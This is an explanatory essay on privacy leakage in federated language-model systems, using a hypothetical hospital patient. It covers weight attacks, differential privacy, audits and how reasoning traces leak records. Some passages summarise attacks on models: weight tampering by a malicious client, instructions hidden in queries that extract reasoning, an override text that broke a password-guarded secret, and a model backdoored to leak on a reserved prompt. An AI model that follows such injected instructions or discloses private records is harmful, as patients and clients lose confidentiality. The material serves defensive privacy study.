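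They attribute this to legal documents in the models' original training data and to items that their labels missed. They also found recovery rates of 23% and 26% with two models that, they argue, had not seen Chinese legal documents before. But lucky guesses could produce similar rates, so these rates don't establish how much came from the victim. The experiment shows that some records probably leak across clients, but the 682 new items are a better guide to the scale than the 56.6%. Tests of a merged model should also include the original model.

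Many tests look only at the final model, so they may miss details that earlier versions leak. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 clients over 700 rounds, with the server choosing 20 clients at random each round. They planted canaries, which are invented phone numbers, card numbers and addresses, in some clients' data. The shared model remembered a canary best just after a round that included the client holding it, then gradually forgot it while learning from other clients. Snapshots from those rounds revealed more canaries than the final model did. A client that keeps old copies of the model can therefore recover details that the final version has largely forgotten.

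The attacker is a malicious client that knows the standard wording before each secret. It used the pattern of weight changes to identify the victim's rounds, and found 86% of them even with a single victim. It then altered its copies of the model to strengthen the memorisation and recovered 125 of 200 canaries from Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model. When it also sent manipulated updates during training, it recovered 137, and with information from the server it recovered 142. With the server's help, it recovered 80 of 125 real private items from the Enron e-mails. Rashid and colleagues counted a success if any of the model's three best outputs was right, and in some tests they planted canaries up to 50 times each. Repetition makes memorisation easier, but it isn't unrealistic, since more than half of the Enron items also occurred at least twice.

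### Weights and text compared

Recovering details about the harbour pilot from a weight update takes expertise, computing time and favourable conditions, and the result may be wrong. A reasoning trace can contain those details in readable form, so text is usually the more direct risk for a single patient in a single round.

Weights put more records at risk, however, because a training round can process every file in the hospital, while a FERA trace draws on the few worked examples that best match a query. Every copy of the model also contains any details it memorised. Quayside can ask the network to search its logs for "pilot" and delete the sentence, but removing a phone number from trained weights is much harder.

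A server can add up clients' numerical updates under encryption and learn only the total. This blocks attacks that need an individual client's update. It does little to stop attacks by clients, because they still receive the merged model. When Rashid and colleagues encrypted the updates in a test with GPT-2, the number of private Enron items the attacking client recovered fell only from 67 to 64. Text can't be summed this way, and FERA's server needs each trace in plain text.

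### Where text-only systems remain exposed

FERA trains no model and sends no gradients, so its server has no updates to invert and its clients have no shared weights to probe. The same is true of systems that exchange only prompts or skill files. Concordia is an exception because its clients also send the weights of a scorer that they tuned on private data. None of the studies above tested a component this small, so how much it leaks is unknown.

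The server could still extract private records if a client fine-tunes its own model on them and then uses that model to answer the server's queries. Guo and Hu's attacks require only the ability to submit text and read the output, which the server has. The server may even have an advantage over a curious client, because it queries the victim's local model rather than an averaged one. Rashid and colleagues expect a victim's data to influence its local model more than the merged model. FERA's clients don't fine-tune their models, but the models can repeat patient records from their input without having memorised them.

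The risk also returns if the server later trains a model on its collected traces and distributes that model. The model could memorise the pilot's story and reproduce it for any client whose prompt elicits it.

Intermediate rounds matter for text too. The pilot might appear in the merged reasoning that the hospitals receive after the second round but not in the final answer, so an audit of final answers alone would miss him.

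## Why keeping data local is not differential privacy

Random noise weakened or stopped several of the attacks on model weights. Differential privacy also usually relies on noise. Like the EDPB's test, it compares the output produced with a patient's file to the output produced without it. Because a language model may write a different trace each time, differential privacy compares probabilities. It requires every possible output to have a similar probability with or without the file, for every possible file.

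FERA is data-local but not differentially private. The reverse is also possible, as when a statistics office collects everyone's raw answers in one building and publishes only differentially private tables.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output. For Quayside, M is everything the hospital runs to answer a query, and the output is the whole outgoing message. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. As Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) state it in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

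P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

S can be any set of outputs, such as all traces that mention a harbour pilot. The probability of such a trace with the pilot's file in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much the output can reveal about the file's absence as well as its presence.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1 the file can raise a probability by about 11%, and at ε = 1 it can multiply it by 2.7. The parameter δ (delta) allows for outputs that exceed this limit, and it has to be tiny because it permits complete failures. Near and Darais (2023) give an example in their draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A procedure that picks one of n people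 at random and publishes that person's record unaltered can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n, which is 0.000125 for a hospital with 8,000 patients.

Near and Darais consider δ = 0.00001 reasonable in most cases. That value applies to each patient separately, so a procedure with an 8% chance of publishing one randomly chosen patient's file would still meet it in a hospital of 8,000 patients. Each patient's risk would be 0.08 / 8,000 = 0.00001.

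M also has to be random. If Quayside's model always gives the same answer to the same input, and the pilot's file changes that answer, some output has probability 1 with the file and 0 without it. The inequality then holds only if δ = 1, which gives no protection. Many systems do sample their tokens at random, but nobody has adjusted that randomness to hide a patient. The word "pilot" may be thousands of times more likely with the pilot's file in the model's input than without it.

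### What an observer can guess

Differential privacy is easier to understand as a limit on how well an attacker can guess. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attacker who compares two datasets that differ only in one person's record, Jessie's, and tries to work out which one produced the output. At Quayside, the attacker would know every file except the pilot's, read the trace, and guess whether the pilot's file was in the data.

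The attacker can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a guess that the file was there when it wasn't, and a miss is a guess that it wasn't there when it was. Kairouz and colleagues prove that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when the probabilities of these mistakes satisfy both

P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(miss) ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε · P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ 1 − δ

for every pair of neighbours and every method of guessing. At ε = 1, for example, an attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time will notice the pilot's file in at most 13.6% of the cases where it is present.

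Adding the two inequalities gives a simpler limit. If a fair coin decides whether the file goes into the data, and δ is negligible, the probability that an attacker correctly guesses whether it was included is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 73% at ε = 1, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The limit doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power or prior knowledge of the pilot, so it also holds for a nurse at Eastfield with a brother at the port.

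### A trace that sometimes names a patient

Suppose that Quayside's trace for a certain query contains the pilot's name with probability 0.05 when his file is in the data, and never when it is absent. Let S be the set of all traces with his name in them. The definition then requires

0.05 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

so δ must be at least 0.05. This is 5,000 times the usual 0.00001, and no choice of ε can make up for it, because e^ε multiplies zero. The true δ may have to be higher still, since traces that mention his job or the date of his bleed could also give him away.

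A name can sometimes appear without the file. The model may invent it, or find it in somebody else's record. Suppose, then, that the pilot's name would appear anyway with probability 0.001, and that the designer wants to keep δ at 0.00001. Now

0.05 ≤ e^ε · 0.001 + 0.00001

which means that e^ε is at least 49.99 and ε at least 3.9. Again this is a minimum, calculated from one set of outputs.

The next table gives the highest chance that each ε allows of the name appearing with the file, assuming the same δ and the same 0.1% chance of it appearing without the file.

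| ε | Highest accuracy for an attacker after a fair coin toss | Highest chance that the trace names the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee permits a system that names the pilot almost every time. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while many real deployments use values up to 20. In experiments, values at the high end don't always give meaningful privacy, although this depends heavily on the situation. The figures in the table are worst cases, so a system with ε = 10 may leak far less than the guarantee permits.

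The 5% is a made-up figure, and a careful hospital might do much better. But a designer who knows only that a system is data-local can't assign δ any value below 1.

### Repeated rounds

Federated systems send many messages, and the risks add up. If each of 20 rounds has an independent 5% chance of naming the pilot, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Privacy loss also grows when guarantees are combined, which the literature calls composition. If each of k messages is (ε, δ)-differentially private, together they are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. For 20 messages with δ = 0.05, this sum gives δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy. Kairouz and colleagues show that 1 − (1 − δ)^k can replace kδ, which lowers the total δ to 0.64.

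Actual FERA rounds wouldn't be independent. A model that overlooks the pilot's file in the first round may well overlook it in the next, which would keep the overall risk closer to 5%. But once his name enters the merged reasoning, the hospitals may repeat it. Without a guarantee for each message, someone would have to measure these effects.

The composition rules hold even if the attacker chooses each query after reading the earlier answers, provided each message uses its own fresh randomness. They therefore also cover an operator who chooses queries to confirm a rumour about the pilot.

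This protection is expensive in a service that never stops. Take a hospital that sends 600 traces a day, and suppose each trace satisfies a very strict ε of 0.01. The simple sum for one day is ε = 6. For many small values there is a tighter formula, which Kairouz and colleagues quote from earlier work and then improve on:

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃))

Here δ̃ is a small addition to δ. With δ̃ = 0.00001, the total ε is about 1.24 after a day and 8.2 after thirty days. Near and Darais recommend treating ε as a budget for all analyses of the same data. A service that accepts new queries indefinitely has to forecast how many it will receive and refuse further queries once the budget is gone. Quayside has to count every query against the pilot's budget, even those unrelated to him, because its software compares his file with each query to decide whether the file is relevant.

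### Whose data, and whom they must trust

Two guarantees with the same ε and δ can protect very different things, depending on which datasets count as neighbours. In federated learning, according to Avent and colleagues, neighbours usually differ in all the records of one client. This suits phones, where a client is one person with thousands of messages. But a hospital is one client with thousands of patients, and per-client protection would require Quayside's output to look much the same with or without its entire archive. Per-record protection hides each record individually, which reduces accuracy less and is closer to what a patient expects.

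A differential privacy guarantee also depends on where noise is added. In the central version, a trusted party collects the data and adds noise to the results before releasing them. In the local version, each contributor adds noise before sharing anything. This removes the need for a trusted party, but the noise from all the contributors accumulates. Deployments of the local version need huge numbers of reports, up to a billion for the messaging company Snap, according to Avent and colleagues. Near and Darais write that Apple's system for estimating the popularity of emojis gives useful results only for the most popular ones. A federation of three hospitals has too few contributors to average out the noise.

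Lowy and Razaviyayn propose a version of differential privacy that fits hospitals better in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021). Patients generally trust their own hospital, they observe, but may have no reason to trust the server or the other hospitals. They therefore require all the messages a hospital sends, taken together, to satisfy differential privacy for each record, whatever the other hospitals send.

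| Version | Who adds the noise | Whom a patient has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, before it releases results | Their own hospital, the server and the other hospitals |
| Per record at each hospital (Lowy and Razaviyayn) | The hospital, before a message leaves | Their own hospital |
| Local | The patient, before giving data to the hospital | Nobody |

Avent and colleagues also use "local" for any client that adds noise before sending, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether a hospital's patients have to trust the hospital.

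A central guarantee wouldn't help the pilot in FERA, because the server reads the traces before it produces any output that noise could protect. The transcript version would help, and because further processing can't weaken a differentially private message's guarantee, the protection would extend to the merged reasoning, the model company's logs and any stolen copies. Each hospital could also choose its own ε.

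The requirement is strict because it covers everything the hospital sends. If Quayside rewrote its traces with differential privacy but sent the exact entropy scores alongside them, the guarantee for the traces wouldn't cover the scores. Near and Darais warn about such side releases and about response times. Removing the hospitals' names from the traces isn't enough either, because it adds no randomness to the patient information in them.

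### Why a clean audit is not a guarantee

A designer without differential privacy can still measure leakage with an entity audit, in which the auditor lists names and other private details from the client's data and counts how many reappear in outgoing messages. This gives an average rate, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every patient, including the least protected. Suppose an audit of Quayside's traces checks 1,000 patients and finds one name, a leakage rate of 0.1%. Every patient may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, or 999 patients may never appear while the pilot appears every time a doctor asks about warfarin and co-trimoxazole. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, δ has to be close to 1. In a system that looks for the most similar past case, the least protected patient is likely to be someone with an unusual and informative history.

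An audit tests only some attacks. For example, a search for names would miss a patient described as "the man who brings the ferries in". The guarantee of differential privacy covers every feature of the output, so nobody has to decide in advance which details could identify a patient.

A differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on privacy loss, while an audit can establish only a lower limit. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that outputs a lower limit on the true privacy parameter, with a stated confidence. If this limit is higher than the claimed parameter, the claim is false. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive, as Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) stress in *Picture the Epsilon*, a study of audits for software that generates faces. For example, an audit that reliably finds the pilot's name in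 5% of traces when his file is included, and never when it is left out, would refute a claim of δ = 0.00001.

Audits can miss even blatant failures. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes an audit of an algorithm with a claimed ε of 4. The auditors invented 200 users, put each into the data with probability one half, ran the algorithm, and guessed from its output which users had been included. To check the audit, they repeated it with the noise switched off, which removed all protection. All 100 of their guesses were correct, but the audit still didn't reject the claim. An algorithm with ε = 4 may allow 98.2% correct guesses, so 100 out of 100 could happen by luck about one time in six. The paper estimates that the audit would need 2,000 or more invented users, or access to the algorithm's internal values.

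More testing helps, but *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018) proves that verifying a guarantee takes at least as many runs as telling two neighbouring datasets apart from their outputs. Good privacy makes the datasets hard to tell apart, so a well-protected system takes especially many runs to verify from outside.

Some leaks appear only under conditions that the auditor doesn't try. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, planted secrets in language models and ran a set of audits on them, none of which caught every leak. One model reproduced its secret word for word in response to a single reserved prompt, yet it passed commonly used audits, because they measured how well the model predicted the secret's own text without that prompt. An attacker has to control how a model is trained or served to build one like this, so the experiment isn't evidence that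 ordinary systems behave this way. But a milder version could easily happen in FERA. If the pilot's file enters the model's input only for queries about warfarin and infections, an audit that uses only diabetes queries won't detect a leak from it.

An audit can also report a leak where none exists. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) give the example of a procedure that always produces the same output and so reveals nothing. Suppose an auditor compares the procedure's training books, all published before 2020, with other books published after 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic, and the auditor may mistake this for a privacy leak. The same mistake could occur at Quayside if an auditor compared last year's patients with next year's. Randomly choosing which records to use for training prevents this, and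 Cebere and colleagues propose statistical corrections for audits where random selection is impossible.

The statistics can fail even when the comparison is fair. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues tested four methods that produce an "epsilon", using simulated data with known privacy. Two of the methods gave large values even when two people's outputs had identical distributions. Converting a classifier's results directly to epsilon often gave infinity. The sound method, which involved selecting an attack on one set of data and testing it on another, often gave a lower bound of zero. An "empirical epsilon" in a paper therefore needs as much scrutiny as a claim of differential privacy.

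Audits are still useful. As Cebere and colleagues point out, they can expose programming errors in systems that are supposed to be differentially private, and they can measure leakage in systems that make no formal privacy claim. FERA makes no such claim, and a hospital considering joining it would learn much more from a leakage rate measured on realistic patient files than from the description "data-local".

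### What differential privacy leaves open

Even correctly implemented differential privacy permits conclusions that a patient may dislike. If Quayside's data show that co-trimoxazole and warfarin together often cause bleeding, anyone who knows that the pilot takes both can infer that he is at risk. The inference would be just as strong without his file, provided enough other patients had the same experience. Near and Darais state this limit. It is hardly a defect, since the hospitals want to exchange general medical knowledge.

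Secrets that are easy to guess get less protection than random ones. Che and colleagues calculate when differential privacy alone keeps the chance of extracting a secret below some level τ, for an attacker who may submit a list of m guesses. With δ = 0, a sufficient condition is

H ≥ ε log₂ e + log₂(m / τ)

where H measures in bits how unpredictable the secret is to someone who knows everything except the output. For ε = 4, one guess and a 1% risk, the secret needs about 12.4 bits. A random ten-digit patient number has 33 and is safe. A birthday without the year has only about 8.5, and at ε = 4 an attacker's chance of naming the right day could rise from 1 in 365 to about 15%.

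Repetition weakens a per-record guarantee. Suppose the pilot's bleed appears in five records: a discharge letter, a pharmacy note and three follow-up reports. With ε = 1 per record, an attacker can detect the presence of any one of them with at most 73% accuracy. For all five together, the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of records gives ε = 5, which allows up to 99.3% accuracy. Che and colleagues prove that for exact copies the true limit is lower than this rule suggests, but it still rises with the number of copies.

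Near and Darais suggest checking this by writing down the two situations an attacker would want to tell apart, here "the pilot bled" and "the pilot did not bleed", and asking whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours under the claimed guarantee. Under per-record protection they aren't, because they differ in five records. Near and Darais therefore recommend protecting all of a person's data as the default.

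In free text, it can be hard to tell which data count as one person's. Near and Darais mention an e-mail that one person writes about another. Similarly, the file of the pilot's wife may record that she has slept badly since his bleed, and a guarantee for his own file would not cover that sentence. An entity audit has an advantage here because it can search the outgoing traces for his name, whichever file the name came from. Methods for generating differentially private text exist, but the ε of each is meaningful only once one person's data has been defined.

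The final NIST guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) appeared in March 2025, with changes that NIST describes as making the draft more precise. NIST says the guidelines should help people assess claims such as a vendor's assurance that nobody could ever be re-identified. A claim that gives only ε is also incomplete. By the draft's calculation, the same system can report ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, and the smaller ε looks better only because its δ is far too large. The period that ε covers matters as much as δ. The hospital with 600 traces a day could truthfully advertise an ε of 0.01 per trace, while the ε for a patient whose file stays in the system for a month is 8.2.

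## How client information enters generated text

FERA lacks differential privacy, so anyone who designs or judges a similar system needs to know how patient details get from a hospital's files into the generated text. The client's model takes private records as input and writes for readers outside the hospital, and details from those records can enter its text in several ways.

### Copying an example word for word

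If the server's query closely resembles one of the private worked examples in the client's prompt, that example's own reasoning is a likely continuation. Quayside's model might write:

> "52M, harbour pilot, warfarin 5 mg. Co-trimoxazole started 12 March, readmitted 17 March with GI bleed. Change antibiotic."

The doctor asked about a woman of 70. Apart from the last two words, this is the pilot's file, abbreviations included.

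*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates an attack in which an outsider's query makes a model output the private examples in its prompt. In this scenario, a healthcare institution uses clinical records to answer users' questions, a position close to Quayside's. Verbatim copying is at least easy to detect, because the hospital can compare every outgoing sentence with its records.

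### Restating the input while reasoning

Models that reason in steps often begin by writing down the facts in their input:

> "The closest case is Tomas Reyne, 52, who has been on warfarin since 2019. The query is about a 70-year-old woman, so his dose doesn't apply, but the interaction with co-trimoxazole does, and she should avoid it."

The argument would have worked equally well with "Patient A" in place of the name, so an instruction to use placeholders looks like an easy remedy.

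In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested that remedy on personal assistants, language models that run errands for a user. They invented 20 user profiles with 26 fields each, from name and age to medication and religious beliefs, and combined them with eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. Each prompt contained a whole profile and asked the assistant for one field, for a total of 4,160 prompts (20 × 26 × 8). An assistant should give the user's age to a doctor's office, for example, but not to a restaurant. The prompt also told the reasoning models to replace private values in their reasoning traces with placeholders such as "[name]". The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to extract the personal data from each trace and compared the results with the profile.

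The eight reasoning models almost never used a placeholder. Between 19% and 78% of their traces contained at least one private field. The last two columns of the table come from a further experiment on anonymised reasoning.

| Model | Traces with a placeholder | Traces with private data | Change in utility after anonymising (points) | Change in privacy of answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.5% | 51.9% | −13 | +6 |
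| R1-Llama-70B | 0.4% | 52.9% | −15 | +3 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0.2% | 53.7% | −15 | +4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.5% | 51.4% | −12 | +2 |
| s1-32B | 0.8% | 19.1% | −10 | 0 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.9% | 78.0% | −3 | +10 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.1% | 54.6% | −2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 49.5% | +5 | 0 |

s1-32B rarely used placeholders, so its low figure doesn't mean that it followed the instruction. Its reasoning also ran into the final answer in 26.4% of outputs, the highest rate of any model, compared with an average of 5.55%. Green and colleagues detected this by searching the answers for words that typically open a reasoning trace, such as "Okay" or "Alright". In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used the placeholder correctly and refused to give the user's age, but then started reasoning again inside the answer and wrote that the user was 41. A client that sends only final answers may therefore still accidentally send some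 of the model's reasoning.

When Green and colleagues sorted 100 trace leaks by hand, 74.8% of their labels were for recollection of a single value. For example, a model deciding whether to share the user's age began by writing down the age. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to do this. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy of the answers improved by 9.85 points on average, but the share of traces with private data rose by 12.35 points. That may be worthwhile for an assistant that hides its trace, but a FERA client sends the trace to the server.

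In the anonymising experiment, Green and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, replaced each private value they detected with a placeholder, and had the model answer from the cleaned trace. On average, utility (the share of appropriate fields that the model gave out) fell by 8.13 points, while privacy (the share of cases with no inappropriate disclosure in the answer) rose by 3.13 points. The results differed greatly between models. The placeholders had little effect on privacy for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, apparently because these models take values from the prompt whatever the trace contains.

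A federated client could avoid part of this loss. Quayside's model can finish its trace and answer with all the details available, and the hospital can clean the trace just before sending it. The client's own answer then stays the same. The server's merge might get worse because its model has less to check, but the experiment with assistants didn't measure that.

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) shows another reasoning trace that repeats private details. The open model GPT-OSS-20B was asked to announce an invented employee's promotion without giving his name, staff number or e-mail address. The announcement omitted all three, but the trace repeated them, and at one point the model proposed a placeholder that contained the e-mail address.

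In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put 11 types of invented personal data into prompts for six models and asked for the data. The models repeated it in 52.3% of tests, and in 86.3% when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning. Some of the increase may come from the format, since that prompt also required a structured list of steps. With the step-by-step prompt, the models revealed credit-card and social security numbers in 55.0% of tests, and names, sexes, job titles and company names in 98.3%. Ahrend and colleagues classify a job title as a mild risk, but for the harbour pilot it may be as revealing as a name.

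### Using a real case as an illustration

Sometimes the private case strengthens the argument. Asked whether a patient with certain blood-sugar readings should start insulin now, Quayside's model might write:

> "Yes. A night-shift baker with the same readings waited a month and lost two toes."

FERA's merging step may favour sentences like this because it revises reasoning that looks unsupported. A general explanation of how high blood sugar causes damage would also count as support, but the baker's file is already in the model's input, which makes a concrete justification easy to write. Deleting the sentence would weaken the argument. Replacing the baker with "a patient with the same readings" would keep the evidence and remove his job, though a neighbour might still recognise him from the lost toes.

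### File names, field names and constants

Agents that write software or handle documents can leak details through parts of a message that look technical. In the FederatedSkill system of Yang and colleagues, a client's message consists of file paths with the full contents of each file, a list of files to delete, a one-sentence summary and the reward for the task. A hospital's agent might send this:

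> File: "warfarin/scripts/reyne_check.py". Code: "if inr > 6.3 and pilot_licence == 'active': alert()". Summary: "Adds a check that would have caught the March bleed."

The file name contains the patient's surname, and the field name "pilot_licence" reveals his occupation. The constant 6.3 is his own INR (a standard measure of how slowly blood clots) from the day he bled, although it looks like a general medical threshold.

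Yang and colleagues' software rejects absolute paths and paths that lead out of the skill library. This check keeps files in the right folder but doesn't screen their names for private details. The summary is meant to explain why the client made the change, and the reason will often be a private case. The language model that runs the agent's tasks also judges which lessons are general enough to send.

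Public skill libraries contain leaks of this kind. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 skills from a large collection and found that 520, about 3%, exposed credentials. In 76.3% of cases, finding the problem required analysing the instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions may tell an agent to print a script's settings, and the code may store a password in those settings. The 76.3% figure suggests that checking the instructions alone would miss many leaks, though the 3% rate doesn't predict how often a hospital's patches would leak patient data.

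### Paraphrase and combinations of details

A model can leave out every name and number and still tell a recognisable story:

> "A head teacher hid her seizures from the school for years and went on driving. Ask this patient about driving too."

Anyone who works at the school might guess who this is. The percentages from Green and Ahrend mostly exclude such cases, because Green and colleagues required an exact match with the profile in their main test, and Ahrend and colleagues counted only words that reappeared from the prompt. *Dynamic Agent Skills* also describes attacks on paid skills, in which an attacker can work out what a skill does in only a few interactions while recovering little of its exact text. The content of a private document can leak in the same way.

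Northgate's model might instead string together several quasi-identifiers:

> "A woman of 44, pregnant with twins after a kidney transplant, who commutes from the islands. Avoid ibuprofen."

Many women in the region are 44, and quite a few people commute from the islands, but probably only one patient fits the whole description. In this example, the reader has to combine the details. The client's model can also combine them before it sends anything, and then the message contains the conclusion.

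*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem. In its opening example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for their manager. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then mentions in the report that the employee may be looking for a job, which none of the four sources reveals alone.

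The benchmark has 1,000 synthetic tasks of this type. Each offers six tools, two to five of which return information the task needs along with a fragment of the secret. The revised version tests six 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, they completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 leaked least, at 86.4%. Language-model judges counted any text that stated or clearly implied the secret, including paraphrases. A manual check of 30% of the benchmark matched their verdicts on completion and leakage 90.3% of the time.

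Qiao and colleagues then turned on reasoning in four of the models and scored the reasoning traces and final answers separately. The secret appeared in 82.4% of traces and 81.4% of answers, but not always in the same runs.

| | Secret in the answer | No secret in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret in the trace** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **No secret in the trace** | 402 | 303 |

In 11% of the 4,000 runs, only the trace disclosed the secret, and in another 10%, only the final answer did. A federated client that sends both therefore has to check the trace as well as the answer.

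### What an answer or a score implies

An answer can reveal something about the client's records without describing a patient at all. Suppose a doctor asks about a child with stomach pain who lives in the old shipyard quarter, and Quayside replies:

> "Test for lead first." Average entropy: 0.2 bits per token.

Lead poisoning is a known but uncommon cause of stomach pain, so a reader could reasonably infer that Quayside has treated such cases in that quarter. If few families live there, the inference is about particular children.

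The low entropy strengthens this suspicion, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the score = odds before × P(low score | similar case on file) / P(low score | no similar case)

Suppose the server's operator initially puts the chance that Quayside has such a case at 5%. If low scores occur for 80% of queries with a similar case on file and 10% of those without, one low score raises the chance to 30%. A second low score on a related query raises it to 77% if the two scores are independent, which they may not be.

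*Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a design in which clients send only scores. The coordinator proposes several candidate reward functions, which are formulas for rating an agent's work, and each client returns one score per candidate. The paper concludes that leakage stays small because so few numbers leave the client. This is plausible for a single round, and a score can't contain text from a file. But five scores between 0 and 1, each with two decimals, have 101⁵ (about 10.5 billion) possible combinations. In practice, most of that capacity would carry no private information, although a coordinator that writes the candidates itself could try to make the scores reveal more, for instance with a formula that rewards mentions of lead.

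### Fragments from several rounds

Details that are harmless in one message can identify a patient once a reader combines several. Suppose Quayside serves a town of 60,000 people and its model uses the baker's file for three queries about diabetes. The traces contain these phrases:

> Round 1: "One patient on permanent night shifts healed slowly."
>
> Round 2: "A man in his forties ignored the numbness."
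>
> Round 3: "A patient who had moved from Portugal missed the foot check."

If one resident in 20 works nights, one in 15 is a man in his forties and one in 50 comes from Portugal, the number of people who fit all three descriptions is about

60,000 × 1/20 × 1/15 × 1/50 = 4

This assumes the three traits are independent, which they probably aren't. Still, only one of the four or so candidates is likely to have serious diabetes.

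The reader also has to know that the phrases describe the same man. FERA's selection of examples makes this easier to infer, because similar queries retrieve similar records. Three traces about slow-healing feet from the same small hospital may well draw on one file. FERA also repeats each query over several rounds, so the client's model writes about the same retrieved cases each time and may mention different details.

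The server's drafts could lead clients to reveal more information. For example, the merged reasoning might mention a baker who lost three toes. Quayside's model would receive this draft along with the correct file, and its next trace could plausibly begin "It was two toes, after a month's delay". This is conjecture, but language models often correct errors in the text they receive, and FERA asks its clients to improve on the draft.

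Some servers keep a memory of each client by design. In FederatedSkill, the server keeps a table of which tasks each client can and can't do and a separate record of that client's typical failures, and it updates both every round. Yang and colleagues use this memory to tailor the skill library to each client. The notes are supposed to be abstract, such as that a model often misuses a tool, but private details that slip into several patches could end up together in the same record.

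Qiao and colleagues' results suggest that splitting a secret into many fragments offers little protection once a language model has them all. The leakage rate was 78.7% for secrets split into two fragments and 93.4% for secrets split into five. In a separate test with two models, the rate was nearly the same whether the fragments arrived one after another (85.5%) or together (85.9%). However, all these tasks required the model to use every fragment. A server that receives fragments of information about a patient weeks apart, among thousands of other traces, would first have to find the ones that belong together.

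### How a server's queries draw out particular facts

An operator who chooses the queries can target useful fragments instead of waiting for them to appear. *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (2026) describes a system in which the server broadcasts a query and every client returns its best-matching private documents with their retrieval scores. The query directly determines which documents leave the client, so the design runs the server inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware meant to keep the data from the server's operator. A FERA query makes the same kind of selection one step earlier, before the client's model writes.

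An operator can exploit this by changing one detail at a time. Two queries might describe the same foot wound, once for a night-shift baker and once for an office clerk. Suppose Quayside answers the query about the baker with this trace:

> "Don't wait. Delay has already cost a patient in this situation two toes."

If the answer about the clerk contains only general advice, the operator learns that Quayside probably treated a baker, and can vary the age or the month next. This method is more powerful when there are several clients. Qiao and colleagues describe earlier work by Patil and colleagues in which an adversarial agent questioned, in turn, other agents that each held part of the data, and combined their answers to work out sensitive facts about a person.

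A malicious server could also hide instructions in a query. Green and colleagues appended a request to repeat any text that began like a reasoning trace. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private field that a similar request for the system prompt did not. A FERA server already receives the trace, so this attack matters more for clients that do not send their reasoning to the server.

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had to keep a secret from anyone without the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash protected both the secret and the password every time when people without the password made ordinary requests. It protected both only 40.4% of the time when the request was placed in a standard text containing instructions to obey and a claim that no password rule existed. With the same text, GPT-4o still protected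 both every time, but it also refused most people who gave the correct password.

An honest-but-curious operator wouldn't send such instructions and might not need them. Green and colleagues labelled 10.9% of leaks in final answers "good faith", meaning the model gave out the data simply because somebody asked for it.

### From assistants to federated clients

None of these experiments tested a federated client. The failure of placeholder instructions probably applies to FERA's clients too, because it concerns how models treat private text in their input, and these clients have private text in theirs. One of FERA's client models, Llama 3.1 8B, is the base of R1-Llama-8B, which put private data into 52% of its traces. But R1-Llama-8B was further trained to reason at length. Green and colleagues found that ordinary models prompted to think step by step write shorter traces with less private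 data, so a FERA client may leak less often than R1-Llama-8B.

These percentages don't apply to other settings. Green and Ahrend asked their models about the private fields directly, whereas a doctor who asks about an antibiotic isn't asking for the pilot's name. If models mainly recall what a question is about, a medical query should bring out diagnoses, drugs and dates more often than names, and searching the output only for names would understate the leakage. Qiao and colleagues designed every task so that its fragments added up to a secret, and they warn against reading their rates as estimates for real deployments. They also found, more generally, that a model can do a task well and still disclose something the task didn't require, which applies to any client that sends text.

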